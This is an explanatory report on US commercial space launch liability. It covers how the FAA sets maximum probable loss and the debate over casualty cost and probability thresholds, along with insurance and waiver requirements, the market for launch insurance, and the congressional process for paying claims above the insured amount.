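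The institute had little data because no FAA-licensed launch had caused a third-party casualty, and airlines and insurers treat what they pay to victims as confidential. The researchers would ideally have used a distribution of past payouts, showing how often claimants received each amount, but they could not access any database that would provide one. GAO noted that the researchers found significant limitations in every alternative they reviewed. Their estimate is good evidence that $3 million is too low, but it is poor evidence of what the new figure should be. It matches the inflation check, since prices had doubled by the time the institute finished.

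The FAA was right not to use the Department of Transportation's larger figure for the value of a life, which was $9.6 million in 2016. The department used that figure to decide whether safety measures were worth their cost, and calculated it from what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. The MPL concerns the damages that a launch company might owe to victims and their families, which could be much lower.

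In January 2021, officials told GAO that the FAA and its industry advisory committee had settled on $5 million. Three years later, SpARC, the committee advising on the insurance rules, recommended keeping $3 million. Its members cited an average of $5.2 million for a death in private and business aviation, but thought the comparison was not close enough to rely on. They also pointed out that casualties include injuries, some of which would lead to smaller claims than a death. However, a survivor who needs lifelong care can be owed more than a dead victim's family.

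The committee mainly argued that the FAA should not consider the casualty cost separately from the casualty count, because a low cost per casualty may roughly cancel the error if the count is too high. This would be a reasonable defence of the present total, but the committee also wanted the FAA to loosen the threshold, which would lower the count. It even argued that a 1 in 1 million threshold would still be conservative enough to justify $3 million per casualty. The committee was therefore relying on a cautious casualty count while asking the FAA to remove much of that caution. Even if the two errors cancel for one launch, they may not cancel for the next.

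SpARC also pointed out that about 1,000 American launches since 1986 had injured no uninvolved member of the public. That is evidence about how often accidents hurt people, but not about what a court would award after one did. The committee's own report contains some evidence for a higher figure, since it mentions that recent, exceptionally large verdicts in aviation cases have made some insurers more cautious.

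Its argument about affordability is stronger. The FAA estimates that casualties, rather than property, determine about 80 percent of third-party requirements for flight, so raising the casualty cost would raise most requirements nearly in proportion. MPLs are often around $100 million, and raising the casualty cost to $6 million would take many of them to about $200 million. The committee thought requirements of $300 million to $400 million would be unreasonable, and probably unachievable, across the whole industry.

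Insurers and brokers told GAO in 2012 that about $500 million of cover was generally available for a single launch, for 1 percent or less of the amount covered. At that rate, another $100 million would have cost up to $1 million per launch, which a large operator could absorb more easily than the maker of a small, cheap rocket. By law, a licensee need not buy more insurance than the world market offers at reasonable cost. If a realistic casualty cost made insurance too expensive, the FAA could use that provision to lower the requirement openly, whereas using a low casualty cost to do so understates the expected claims.

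### Moving the threshold to 1 in 1 million

In 1996, the licensing office rejected a threshold of 1 in 1 million because it thought the chance of a launch hurting any third party was already about that low, so the MPL would have been zero. SpARC objected that the office had started from the answer it wanted and had no actuarial basis for its number. The history supports that criticism, but the committee's preferred number has no actuarial basis either. An actuary can estimate how large a loss has a 1 in 1 million chance, but someone else must decide whether the launch company or the government should pay for rarer losses.

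The worry about zeros is now less serious. When the committee asked about current missions, the FAA replied that, on general assumptions, a 1 in 1 million threshold was unlikely to produce negligible insurance requirements. This removes the original objection for most launches, but it also weakens the committee's case, which was that the threshold should match the risk the office had estimated in 1996. If launches today still have substantial losses at 1 in 1 million, they are riskier than the office assumed.

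Some licensees could still get a figure of zero. In the hypothetical launch, the chance of any casualty is exactly 1 in 1 million, so the looser threshold gives $30 million. If every accident were 10 percent less likely, the same threshold would give zero, and all the injuries from an accident would fall to the second tier.

The committee also wanted the threshold to match a safety rule that limits each person's chance of becoming a casualty to 1 in 1 million per launch, but the two numbers measure different things. Suppose a rocket flies near 50 people, each with a 1 in 1 million chance of being hit. If they live on 50 separate farms and no accident can hurt more than one of them, the chance that somebody is hurt is about 1 in 20,000, and the casualty figure at the looser threshold is $3 million. If all 50 are in one building and debris would hit either everyone or no one, the chance of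 50 casualties is 1 in 1 million, and the figure is $150 million. Both launches meet the safety rule. SpARC acknowledged that the two calculations differ but argued that they share enough data to justify aligning them.

Its members thought that the safety record gave "some statistical justification" for the change. The record is too short for that. If *n* launches have caused no injuries, the highest injury rate consistent with the record, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, is about

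3 ÷ *n*.

For 1,000 launches this is 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 times the proposed threshold. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1 million would take about 3 million launches without an injury, or 300 years at 10,000 launches a year. The record is equally consistent with the committee's view of the risk and with much more pessimistic views.

The committee took its limit on expected casualties (the average number per launch) from guidance from 2000, which set it at 30 per million launches. Section 450.101 of the current regulations allows 100 per million. The older limit applied separately to debris, toxic releases and distant blast, while the current one covers all three combined. A launch whose danger comes almost entirely from debris can therefore pose more than three times the risk that the committee's figure allows.

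This matters because the safety limit also limits the insurance. As the previous section showed, the casualties at the threshold cannot exceed the expected casualties divided by the threshold probability. At $3 million per casualty, the highest possible figures are:

| Expected casualties allowed per million launches | Threshold of 1 in 10 million | Threshold of 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (the committee's figure) | 300 casualties, $900 million | 30 casualties, $90 million |
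| 100 (current regulation) | 1,000 casualties, $3 billion | 100 casualties, $300 million |

These maximums assume that both calculations cover the same people and hazards, and few launches would come near them. At the present threshold, the $500 million legal ceiling takes effect well before either maximum. At a threshold of 1 in 1 million, public casualties could not bring a launch that meets the safety limit up to that ceiling unless the FAA also raised the casualty cost. A reader relying on the committee's figure would expect casualty requirements of at most $90 million, but the current rules would allow $300 million.

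There is still a case for the looser threshold. The FAA chose the present threshold for a cruder method and has never reviewed it under the new method. Congress created the second tier for improbable losses, and it could reasonably decide that the government should cover more of them, since the government also regulates launch safety. But that would be a decision to give the industry more support, and the committee's statistics do not show that the present threshold is a mistake.

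### Guests near the launch pad

The committee's report is inconsistent about the threshold. In a separate recommendation about visitors, SpARC divided people in or near hazardous areas into three groups. Government personnel involved in the launch would stay at a threshold of 1 in 100,000, and invited observers would move to the same threshold. The uninvolved public would have a threshold of 1 in 10 million, which the committee wanted to abolish a few pages earlier. This may be a drafting error, but a regulation could not follow both recommendations as written.

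The observers include journalists, future customers and officials who come close to the rocket. In November 2020, a licensee asked to bring astronauts' families, officials and others to the launch pad during hazardous operations. The FAA allowed only the families, and required the licensee to accept liability and insure the visitors. In 2021, it also allowed some foreign officials and senior government figures, but excluded customers and the press.

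Invited guests currently count as members of the public, so a few near the pad can raise the MPL considerably. If 20 guests watch from a platform with a 1 in 1 million chance of being hit, covering them requires $60 million of insurance at today's threshold but none at a threshold of 1 in 100,000.

The committee argued that guests, unlike people living nearby, have heard a safety briefing and accepted the danger. That is a good reason to allow them closer, but a weaker reason to buy less insurance. As long as guests remain third parties, they can still claim from the licensee's policy, alongside any residents hurt in the accident. With less insurance, more of the total would fall to the second tier, and the federal government would be paying for a risk that the company chose to create by inviting guests. Requiring guests to waive their claims would address this directly.

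### Who sat on the committee

Of SpARC's 29 voting members, 13 were companies that build or fly rockets and spacecraft, including SpaceX, Blue Origin and United Launch Alliance, and four were insurers or brokers. The rest included trade associations, spaceports, two law schools and a professional society. No member represented taxpayers or people who live near launch sites, although the looser threshold would move costs to taxpayers and could leave nearby residents waiting for Congress to act before they were paid.

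In February 2024, 26 members approved the report as written. Northrop Grumman approved it with editorial comments, and Ascendant Spaceflight Services wanted the FAA to exclude government astronauts, customers and staff from one part of the loss definition. The launch company Astra abstained, and nobody voted against the report. The vote shows broad agreement within the industry, but it is weak evidence that the loss figures are too high, because most of the voters would save money if the FAA lowered them.

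The insurers' votes are slightly more informative, because lower requirements leave them with less insurance to sell. But insurers had told GAO in 2012 that premiums for launch liability policies were small compared with the possible payouts, so some may have been content to sell less.

### Access to the models

SpARC had difficulty testing the figures because it could not see how the FAA produced them. It asked for full access to reports by ARCTOS, the safety contractor that extended the RRAT program to calculate risk profiles. The FAA refused without explaining why. SpARC accepted that the FAA might have legitimate reasons, but complained that its members could not follow the calculation or judge whether it was valid.

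The committee recommended that the FAA publish a detailed account of the method and train companies to use the programs. A company could then estimate its own MPL before choosing a launch site or fixing a route. The committee also recommended that the agency tell each licensee which factors contributed most to its figure, and regularly publish anonymised results for the industry. It thought this would save work for the FAA, where only a few staff can run the programs and interpret the results.

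Greater access to the programs has a drawback, because applicants supply many of the inputs. A company might learn that a stadium accounts for most of its MPL and move the flight path, which would make everyone safer. But it might also learn how much it could save by reporting a slightly lower failure probability, and the example at the start showed how large that saving can be. If the FAA releases the programs, it will have to check applicants' failure estimates more carefully.

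The committee also asked the FAA to pay an independent reviewer to build a separate tool and compare its results with the agency's. This is the committee's most useful recommendation on the MPL, since it would help regardless of whether the present figures are too high or too low. The checks so far have been less independent. In 2014, the FAA hired ACTA both to finish the software for the final version of the risk profile method and to validate it. NASA separately tested RESOLVE, but the FAA no longer prefers that program. The armed forces and NASA use RRAT for their own safety work, which gives some assurance about how it models debris, but less about the rare, extreme accidents that determine the MPL.

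A second model would show how much the calculated loss depends on the modeller's choices. If two competent teams calculated $60 million and $200 million for the same launch, the dispute over the model would seem more urgent than the one over the threshold. A second model would not prove that either was right, though, because both might rely on the same doubtful failure rates.

### No proposed rule yet

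The FAA had evaluated the committee's recommendations by September 2025. It had also researched the casualty cost using public sources and arrived at a recommended amount. Officials told GAO they planned to begin revising Part 440 in early 2026 and would address the casualty cost then. They said they needed until April 2026 to coordinate with other agencies on the threshold.

Neither number had changed by July 2026. The regulation still had the 1 in 10 million threshold, and the FAA does not appear to have proposed a new one since the committee reported in March 2024. The agency has proposed many other changes to launch rules. Its July 2026 plan to waive 13 environmental and similar laws covers four parts of the regulations, according to Mondaq's *All Systems Go*, and Part 440 is not among them. ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing* lists the five proposals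 that followed in October, which concern licence applications and safety analysis.

On 5 November 2026, the FAA announced three more proposals, about when an operator must abort a flight and how to assess an uncontrolled reentry. These could affect insurance indirectly, because the MPL draws on the same safety analysis. AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* reports that one proposal would let operators account for a spacecraft breaking up when they estimate the chance of several casualties at once. If the FAA accepted the same reasoning in its MPL calculations, some reentries would need less insurance even if the threshold and the casualty cost stayed the same.

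The FAA plans a larger overhaul of its licensing rules in 2027. In *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein expects further changes aimed at raising launch capacity, but does not mention the insurance calculation. Until the FAA revises Part 440, licensees will keep insuring against a loss with a 1 in 10 million probability, calculated at $3 million per casualty.

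## Arranging insurance and waivers before launch

Once the FAA has set the maximum probable loss, the licensee must show that it could pay claims after an accident, usually by buying a liability policy. It must also arrange waivers in which the participating companies give up most claims against one another. No licensed launch may begin until both are in place, and the FAA can suspend the licence or impose a civil penalty if the licensee breaks the rules.

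### What the policy must promise

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the policy must protect the companies in the launch and the government, along with their employees and any passengers. The required policy does not cover a passenger's own injuries, because passengers are not third parties, but the insurer pays if an injured outsider sues a passenger. According to the statute's text on CustomsMobile, passengers have this protection until 30 September 2028, although the regulation still gave the old 2025 date in July 2026.

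The insurer must pay from the first dollar of loss unless the licensee agrees to bear the first part of any claim itself. The licensee must then put this deductible in escrow or show that it has that much uncommitted money. If it put a $2 million deductible in escrow and claims came to $5 million, $2 million would come from the escrow account and $3 million from the insurer.

A launch policy stays in force even if the licensee never pays the premium, whereas a business can lose ordinary insurance by failing to pay or by hiding a known fault from the insurer. If the licensee breaks a condition of the policy, the insurer can refuse to protect the licensee but must still protect everyone else the policy covers. Without this rule, the licensee could void coverage for the satellite owner and the engine maker, who have no way of checking what it told the insurer. But the rule seems to leave a gap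 for victims. If the licensee broke a condition and is the only company legally liable, the insurer may have grounds not to pay, and the victims would have to rely on the licensee's own money.

Other terms deal with what happens after an accident. The insurer must pay even if the licensee goes bankrupt, and cannot ask the other companies' insurers to share the cost. It also cannot pay the victims and then sue the maker of a faulty valve to recover the money, unless the claims result from willful misconduct by the government or its agents. The policy limit applies to each accident separately, so one failure does not use up the cover for the next launch.

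Ground Based Space Matters' *Space Insurance* points out that the legal definition of a launch includes preparing the rocket or payload at an American launch site, so cover has to start well before the countdown. For an orbital launch, it must last until 30 days after ignition or payload separation, whichever is later. If a rocket lifts off on 1 June and releases its satellite on 6 June, the policy must run until at least 6 July. A returning spacecraft needs cover for 30 days from the start of its reentry, or longer if the attempt fails and leaves it in orbit.

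The FAA chose 30 days because it thought this was long enough to find out whether a launch had gone normally. Its analyses had found almost no measurable risk to outsiders after a normal launch. If something goes wrong, the FAA can order the licensee to keep its insurance longer. Once the required period ends, the second tier can apply from the first dollar.

The licensee must file its evidence by these deadlines, unless the FAA agrees to others:

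| What the licensee files | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Evidence of an alternative to insurance | 60 days before the licensed activity starts |
| Evidence of insurance | 30 days before the licensed activity starts |
| Signed waivers | 30 days before the licensed activity starts |
| Evidence of insurance for a reentry | 30 days before the launch activities that involve the reentry licensee |
| Evidence of renewal | 30 days before the existing cover expires |

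A company officer certifies that the insurance meets the rules. The insurer signs a certificate listing the terms, amounts and exclusions, and the broker adds a written opinion that the policy complies. After that, the licensee cannot reduce or cancel the cover early without giving the FAA 30 days' notice and getting its approval.

These requirements override any liability terms in the licensee's agreement with a federal launch range once the licensee has met them all. A range can therefore no longer impose its own liability terms, as the Air Force did in the 1980s with its model agreement.

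### Cash, guarantees and broker letters

The U.S. Code's *Liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements* lets a licensee choose between buying insurance and demonstrating financial responsibility in another way. SpARC complained that the FAA seemed to presume other methods were unacceptable and made companies justify them.

Some licensees have deposited the full MPL in an account. This avoids a premium but ties up a lot of money. If a company could earn 5 percent a year by using $100 million elsewhere, keeping that money in the account costs it more than $400,000 a month.

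If a rocket fails and falls into the ocean without hurting anybody, the licensee owes outsiders nothing and wants its deposit back, but the rules do not set out how to get it. SpARC found one published licence that requires the company to consult the FAA and then keep enough in the account to cover the estimated damage. That licence does not include a procedure for the FAA to confirm that there was no damage or to approve a withdrawal.

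The committee proposed that the licensee send the FAA a certificate stating where the rocket came down, how far the debris spread, what injuries and damage the licensee knew of, and how much money it would leave in the account. The FAA would have at most 30 days to object or ask for more information. That would work well for a crash at sea, but 30 days may be too short on land because some injuries and damage take longer to discover. An insurer would normally still have to pay a valid claim that arrived the following year, but a claimant could not collect from an account the licensee had already emptied.

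SpARC also wanted the regulation to name several acceptable alternatives, most of which the hazardous waste industry already uses:

- a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay;
- a surety bond, in which another firm, often an insurer, promises to pay if the licensee does not;
- a guarantee from the licensee's parent company;
- a financial self-test, in which the licensee shows from its own accounts that it could pay.

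A letter of credit or a surety bond gives victims a claim on an outside institution. A parent guarantee or a self-test is weaker, because the accident that produces the claims could also ground the rocket and ruin the whole corporate group. The committee acknowledged that the bankruptcy rule fits only insurance policies, and suggested that money in escrow could give similar protection. It could, but that does not help victims who are relying on a parent company's promise. The committee's draft text would even accept a licensee that had "the ability to obtain" enough money, rather than requiring it to have the money already.

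The committee also recommended abolishing the broker's letter. It argued that the licensee and the FAA already have to check the insurance, so a third check adds only paperwork. The brokers Aon and Marsh voted for the report, which counts in the proposal's favour, since brokers write these letters. But elsewhere the committee argued that the FAA "lacks the expertise to speak definitively on financial matters". If so, the FAA has good reason to want an insurance professional's opinion.

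Another proposal would have the FAA rely on an insurer's licence instead of judging whether the insurer has a good reputation. In July 2026, the regulation still contained the reputation test, the broker's letter and the 60-day deadline for alternatives to insurance.

### Who gives up which claims

The insurance covers claims from outsiders. For losses among the participants, the rules require reciprocal waivers, in which each company agrees to bear losses from damage to its own property and injuries to its own employees, regardless of fault.

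The licensee signs reciprocal waivers of claims with its contractors and direct customers, and must require its contractors to bind their subcontractors. Each customer does the same with its contractors and any customers of its own. If the government is involved in the launch, or the licensee has to insure government property, the FAA also signs an agreement with the licensee and each direct customer. Passengers and crew sign separate waivers with the FAA. The FAA's *Reciprocal Waiver of Claims Requirements* (2024) gives guidance on complying, and the regulation refers companies to it for acceptable forms.

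Many launches now carry satellites for several owners, who may never have dealt with one another. In 2013, before Orbital Sciences launched its Cygnus spacecraft, the FAA had to consider a partial exemption from the rule that a licensee must sign with each customer. The FAA's *Reciprocal Waivers of Claims for Licensed or Permitted Launch and Reentry Activities* (2016) simplified this, and each customer now gives up claims against all the others, including those that signed a different set of waivers. A university that buys space on another company's satellite signs only with that company, not with the licensee or the FAA.

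The FAA does not review the waivers further down the contracting chain. If the licensee fails to bind a subcontractor to a waiver, and that subcontractor sues the satellite owner over damage to the subcontractor's own equipment, the licensee must cover the satellite owner's loss. This gives the licensee a reason to check these waivers itself.

The waivers keep most disputes between the companies out of court. They do not bind outsiders, who can still sue anyone they believe is liable. PolicyRisk's *National and Commercial Space Programs* notes that outsiders must bring these suits in federal court. Employees can also sue companies other than their employer. If one of the satellite owner's technicians sues the launch company, the satellite owner must reimburse the launch company for the claim.

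Under the waivers, the companies give up their claims regardless of fault, even when carelessness caused the harm, but the waivers do not apply to harm caused by willful misconduct.

SpARC's complaints about the waivers were mostly practical. It feared that waiting for the FAA's signature would delay launches as flights became more frequent, and asked for automatic signing when a company used approved wording. It also wanted the FAA to clarify how the waivers apply to someone with two roles. A passenger who pays to bring an experiment aboard may also be a customer. If a passenger carries a friend's watch, the friend may be a customer too, despite having no contract with the launch company.

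### A lost satellite and a neighbour's house

Suppose a valve fails shortly after lift-off and the rocket breaks up. Debris destroys a house near the site and injures its resident. The debris also injures an engineer who works for the satellite's owner. The MPL for third parties is $100 million. This figure and the other amounts in the example are invented.

| Loss | Amount | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
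| Satellite | $200 million | The satellite owner |
| Rocket | $50 million | The licensee |
| Engineer's injuries | $2 million | The satellite owner, as the employer |
| Neighbour's injuries | $1.3 million | The licensee's liability insurer |
| Neighbour's house | $700,000 | The licensee's liability insurer |

The accident causes $254 million of losses, but the required policy pays only $2 million. The neighbour might sue the licensee, the valve maker or both, and the policy covers both companies. If the satellite owner could claim on the same policy, it would compete with the neighbour for the money, and its loss alone would be twice the limit.

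The satellite owner cannot sue the valve maker, even when the fault is clear, so it has to decide before launch whether to insure the satellite. Business Today's *ISRO's 16-satellite launch* (2026) explains that launch insurance can cover a satellite's full replacement value, the cost of the launch and the premium, but some owners choose to fly without it. Going uninsured can ruin a small company. Hindustan Times' *Do tourists going to space need insurance?* reports that an Indian rocket failure in January 2026 destroyed 16 satellites worth $200 million to $250 million, and that most of the start-ups with satellites on board had no insurance.

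Now suppose the licensee's managers knew that the valve had failed its tests and falsified the records so the launch could go ahead. If a court found this was willful misconduct, the waiver would no longer protect the licensee, and the satellite owner could sue it for the $200 million. The required policy would not have to cover that claim, because the satellite owner is not a third party. The licensee would have to pay from its own assets or from any extra insurance it had bought.

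### Injuries to government workers

Under the waiver, a private company bears the loss when its own employee is hurt, but the licensee's insurance covers the claim when a government employee working on the launch is hurt. SpARC argued that covering government employees this way is unlawful and that the government, like every other participant, should be responsible for its own people.

A private company can promise to reimburse the other parties if its employees sue them. The FAA said in 1998 that the government could not do the same without express permission from Congress, because the Anti-Deficiency Act bans unfunded liabilities. The government therefore accepted responsibility only for losses above the required insurance.

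The committee replied that Congress had already given permission. The statute requires the Secretary of Transportation to make a waiver on the government's behalf, under which each party agrees to be responsible for injuries to "its own employees". A later sentence limits the government's waiver to losses above the required insurance, but the insurance it refers to is for government property. The committee argued that the FAA had extended a limit on property claims to cover injuries to people.

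The committee has the better case on the wording. The statute names the government as a party to the waiver, and its only express exception concerns property. The committee also asked why the FAA could accept unfunded liability in the second tier but not for its own staff. This argument is weaker because the government pays second-tier claims only if Congress provides the money, whereas a promise to reimburse companies from the first dollar could create a debt before Congress had voted.

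Changing the rule could also make payment less certain. The insurer now pays a successful claim by an injured range worker. The committee suggested that the FAA could instead include these workers in a request to Congress for money, but the worker or the launch company would then have to wait for Congress to vote. The FAA could ask GAO, which advises agencies on spending law, whether the 1998 interpretation was right. SpARC complained that the FAA had never asked.

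A similar dispute concerns movable government property, such as a satellite waiting at the launch site. The FAA leaves it out of the MPL calculation, but the government may still be able to claim for it on the licensee's property policy. If so, a claim for one satellite could use up insurance that the FAA sized for the buildings, and the insurer might object that it never agreed to cover satellites. SpARC asked the FAA to explicitly exclude movable property from the required insurance.

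### How much insurance is available

In 2012, insurers would cover roughly $500 million for one launch, far more than most licensees needed. GAO found that MPLs ranged from about $23 million to $267 million and averaged about $100 million. One insurer thought cover of $1 billion might be possible, but according to a broker, no launch company had tried to buy more than $500 million.

Expected injuries explain very little of the 2012 price, which was up to $1 million for $100 million of cover. At the current safety limit of 100 public casualties per million launches and the FAA's $3 million per casualty, they come to

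(100 ÷ 1,000,000) × $3 million = $300 per launch.

Property claims add to this, but much of the premium probably compensates insurers for putting their capital at risk and for the chance that the safety model is wrong. Two brokers told GAO that launch liability premiums totaled about $25 million a year worldwide. One $500 million payout would equal 20 years of those premiums.

A loss of that size could quickly raise insurance prices and reduce the available cover, possibly below the amounts the FAA requires. One risk expert expected the opposite in the longer run, because higher prices might attract new insurers. Both could happen, but licensees trying to launch in the months after the accident would still face the shortage.

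There appears to be no newer public estimate of launch liability capacity. More recent figures cover related types of insurance, and most suggest a tighter market. Sellers (2026), in *SpaceX's million-satellite license*, puts the capacity for insuring satellites at well under $1 billion. The Hindustan Times reports that satellite failures led to about $1 billion in claims in 2023, against $557 million in premiums. Some insurers then left the market, and others raised prices by as much as 100 percent.

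These satellite losses are only indirect evidence about launch liability. SpARC noted that some companies sell both kinds of insurance but treat them as distinct businesses. Airline insurance is also relevant because it draws on some of the same capital. Insurance Insider's *Q4 airline renewals* reports that prices rose around 25 percent for standard airline cover and more than 50 percent for American carriers. Launch companies may therefore be paying more than the 2012 rate, but these figures do not show how much more.

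### Small rockets and "reasonable cost"

A $1 million premium adds less than 2 percent to the price of a $60 million launch but 12.5 percent to the price of an $8 million one. A small rocket usually creates less debris, which should reduce its MPL, but brokers told SpARC that they had seen large MPLs for small vehicles. Insurers also assess each company separately and may offer less cover to one with previous claims, so not every licensee could count on the $500 million that GAO found in 2012.

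The FAA cannot require a licensee to buy more insurance than the world market offers "at reasonable cost". The FAA decides what that amount is, and the regulation gives no price or formula. In 2012, this limit would seldom have mattered, because the largest MPL was only about half of the available cover. It would matter if the market shrank or the FAA raised its requirements.

SpARC proposed borrowing a test from federal purchasing rules, under which a cost is reasonable if a prudent person in a competitive business would pay it. The committee said a premium would be reasonable if it fell within the normal range for similar activities outside the space industry, and unreasonable if it would stop the company from competing in the world launch market.

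These explanations can conflict. A premium might be normal for the risk but still too high for a struggling company. If the FAA excused that company from buying full cover, the government would take on more of the risk from the firm least able to pay for an accident. A test based on the market price of the risk would avoid this, though it might keep some small companies from launching.

A jump in insurance prices after a major accident would shift risk in the same way. Suppose a licensee has an MPL of $250 million, but insurers will sell only $150 million of cover at a price the FAA considers reasonable. The licensee insures $150 million, and the second tier starts $100 million lower, even though the rocket is no safer.

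## Getting claims above the insured amount paid

If an accident causes more harm than the licensee's insurance covers, the second tier is supposed to cover the excess, but only Congress can release the money. The law sets out who must report the claims, when the President must propose a payment and how long the Senate may debate it, but it does not oblige Congress to agree. Nobody is known to have used the procedure, so several important points remain unsettled.

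### From the accident to a vote in Congress

Take the rocket that fell on a town, with $150 million of insurance and $400 million of claims. The Code of Federal Regulations and the statute, which PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements* (2026) reproduces, set out these steps for the remaining $250 million:

1. The licensee promptly tells the FAA that the claims exceed its required insurance or probably will. For each claim, it gives the nature, cause and amount, and names anyone else who might have to pay.
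2. The Secretary of Transportation surveys the causes and extent of the damage and reports to Congress.
3. The government chooses whether to join or assist in the defence of the lawsuits.
4. The FAA approves or rejects any part of a settlement that the government would pay.
5. Once a court decision indicates that the total liability may exceed the required insurance, the President has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan. The FAA prepares the plan, which gives the total value of the claims, recommends sources of money and includes any legislation needed.
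6. Congress votes on the plan and on the money.
7. The government pays the successful claims, including reasonable legal costs.

The third and fourth steps protect taxpayers against a careless defence. If a licensee were sure of federal money, it would have little reason to bargain over claims once the settlements in this example passed $150 million. Because it cannot be sure, it still has a reason to resist inflated claims.

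The FAA can also withhold payment if it finds an amount unreasonable, but it must accept an amount set by a final court judgment. A victim with a final judgment is therefore in a stronger position with the FAA than one with a settlement, though neither can force Congress to provide the money.

The President's 90-day deadline runs from the court decision, so if the lawsuits took four years, victims could wait that long without the President missing it. If the companies settled every claim before a court ruled, it is not clear that the deadline would ever start. The survey comes earlier, as soon as the claims are likely to exceed the insurance, but the statute only requires that the report be submitted "expeditiously".

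Once the plan arrives, the Senate must consider it within 60 calendar days of continuous session. A committee has 20 days to report on it. After that, any senator who supports the plan can move to remove it from the committee, and the Senate can debate that motion for at most an hour. Debate on the plan itself lasts at most 10 hours, and senators cannot amend it. If a court ruled on 1 March and the President used all 90 days, the plan would arrive on 30 May and the Senate would have until about 29 July, assuming its session was not interrupted.

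These rules stop a few senators from delaying the plan indefinitely, but the statute sets no matching deadline for the House of Representatives, which must also pass the resolution. Approving the plan also might not release any money, because the resolution's wording, which the statute prescribes, approves a numbered plan and does not mention an appropriation. Congress might have to pass the plan's funding provisions separately.

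### Why some lawyers put "indemnification" in quotation marks

To indemnify someone ordinarily means to guarantee them against a loss. *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry "Indemnification"*, a space lawyer's article in Ground Based Space Matters, puts the word in quotation marks because an offer to hold a vote in Congress doesn't guarantee payment. In her example, a foreign company with $100 million of insurance launches from the United States and causes more than $1 billion of damage. The President would have to send Congress a plan, but Congress might not want to spend public money on a foreign company's accident and could refuse.

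GAO explained in 2012 that the government has no legal liability for second-tier claims until Congress appropriates money, so the federal budget records no obligation before then. Some insurers nevertheless told GAO that they expected the government to pay.

Expecting Congress to pay is reasonable if an accident kills people in an American town, because the victims would have representatives in Congress and the government would have licensed the launch. It is less reasonable if the company is unpopular or Congress is fighting over spending that year. A launch company that thought Congress was 90 percent likely to pay would still have a 10 percent chance of owing the $250 million itself.

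The lawyer also wrote that she had never worked out why the arrangement was so popular with the industry. Her best guess was that forcing the executive branch to ask for the money is better than nothing. The launch companies' position makes more sense if they see the second tier as a head start in the political argument for payment. Without it, a company would have to persuade someone in government after an accident to propose a rescue, write the bill and find time for a debate, all of which the statute provides for in advance.

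Congress could make the government's promise to pay these claims firmer without changing the statute, which already allows payment from money appropriated in advance. *U.S. Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems*, by Tolliver, Fowler and Merrifield, lists a trust fund among the changes industry participants and regulators have suggested. With a fund, victims would not have to wait for a vote, but Congress would have to set aside money for an accident that might not happen for centuries.

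### If Congress refuses or delays

If Congress refused to pay, victims would still have their claims. A victim with a judgment against the launch company could collect from the company's assets and from any insurance it had bought beyond the required amount. If a court had also found the engine manufacturer liable, the victim could pursue that company too. Once those companies ran out of money, the victim would be one of many creditors in a bankruptcy.

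The victim probably could not sue the government for the second-tier money, because the government owes nothing under the statute until Congress acts. If a federal employee's negligence had helped cause the accident, the victim might be able to sue the government separately for that negligence, but that suit would face its own obstacles.

The licensee can lobby Congress, draw on any extra insurance, negotiate to pay the victims over time, or file for bankruptcy. It might also seek a contribution from a supplier that shared the blame. Its contract with the supplier might prevent this, but the waivers would not, because they cover only the companies' own property losses and injuries to their employees.

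A victim abroad could be in a better position than one in the United States, because U.S. liability under the Liability Convention does not depend on how Congress votes. The foreign victim's government could press the claim through diplomatic channels, which is not an option for a victim in the United States.

The United States might then try to recover the money from the licensee. Under the regulation, a licensee remains ultimately responsible for the government's losses from a launch, except for second-tier claims that are "payable" under the statute. The regulation does not specify whether a claim is still payable after Congress has refused to fund it. If it is not, a refusal could leave the licensee owing both the government for damage abroad and victims in the United States.

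### A $6 billion accident

Suppose a licensed launch leads to $6 billion in successful claims, the required insurance is $100 million, and the federal cap is about $4 billion. The second tier then runs from $100 million to about $4.1 billion, leaving about $1.9 billion in claims above it.

The President's plan, however, has its own $1.5 billion limit, which, read literally, does not rise with inflation. Ground Based Space Matters treats the limit as adjusted for inflation, and Congress may well have intended that. The table therefore includes a middle case in which the President proposes $1.5 billion and Congress approves it.

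| Who bears the loss | Congress pays in full | Congress approves $1.5 billion | Congress pays nothing | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | The insurance contract |
| United States | $4.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $0 | An act of Congress |
| Liable companies | $1.9 billion | $4.4 billion | $5.9 billion | Ordinary liability law |

The bottom row gives what the companies would owe, which may be far more than they could pay. If the licensee is the only liable company and can raise $1 billion, the victims receive these amounts:

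- **Congress pays in full:** $0.1 billion + $4 billion + $1 billion = $5.1 billion, or 85 percent of their claims.
- **Congress approves $1.5 billion:** $0.1 billion + $1.5 billion + $1 billion = $2.6 billion, or 43 percent.
- **Congress pays nothing:** $0.1 billion + $1 billion = $1.1 billion, or 18 percent.

The licensee is ruined in all three cases, so the vote determines only how much the victims get. For a smaller accident, such as the one with $400 million of claims, the vote could also determine whether the company survives. The second tier therefore protects the launch industry in moderately large accidents, as it is usually described, but in the very largest nearly all the benefit goes to the victims.

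Extra insurance would help most if Congress refused to fund claims above the insured amount. A licensee that had voluntarily bought another $400 million of coverage could pay victims that much more, bringing their total to $1.5 billion, or 25 percent of their claims.

The statute has no rule for dividing the money when there is too little for everyone. People who settled early might receive their full amounts from the insurance, while those with slow-developing injuries would have to wait for Congress to provide money. The President's plan could propose a fairer division, but only for the federal money.

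### When the government pays from the first dollar

In two situations, the government can pay a claim even if losses have not exceeded the required insurance, but Congress still has to provide the money.

The government may also pay claims for a risk that the insurance policy excludes. The regulation accepts an exclusion as "usual" only if insurance for that risk is not commercially available at reasonable rates, and an officer of the licensee must certify this to the FAA before the launch. Under the regulation, the government "shall" provide for payment of the excluded claims, but under the statute the Secretary only "may" do so. The word "shall" gives victims little assurance, because a regulation cannot give them a right to money that Congress has not provided.

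A nuclear payload shows how this might work. Some spacecraft carry plutonium, and a generator converts the heat from its decay into electricity. NASA's Mars rovers Curiosity and Perseverance each use 4.8 kilograms of plutonium oxide. Companies are also designing fission reactors to power spacecraft and settlements. According to Tolliver and colleagues, space insurance generally does not cover radioactive contamination, accidental nuclear chain reactions or the long periods over which claims might arrive.

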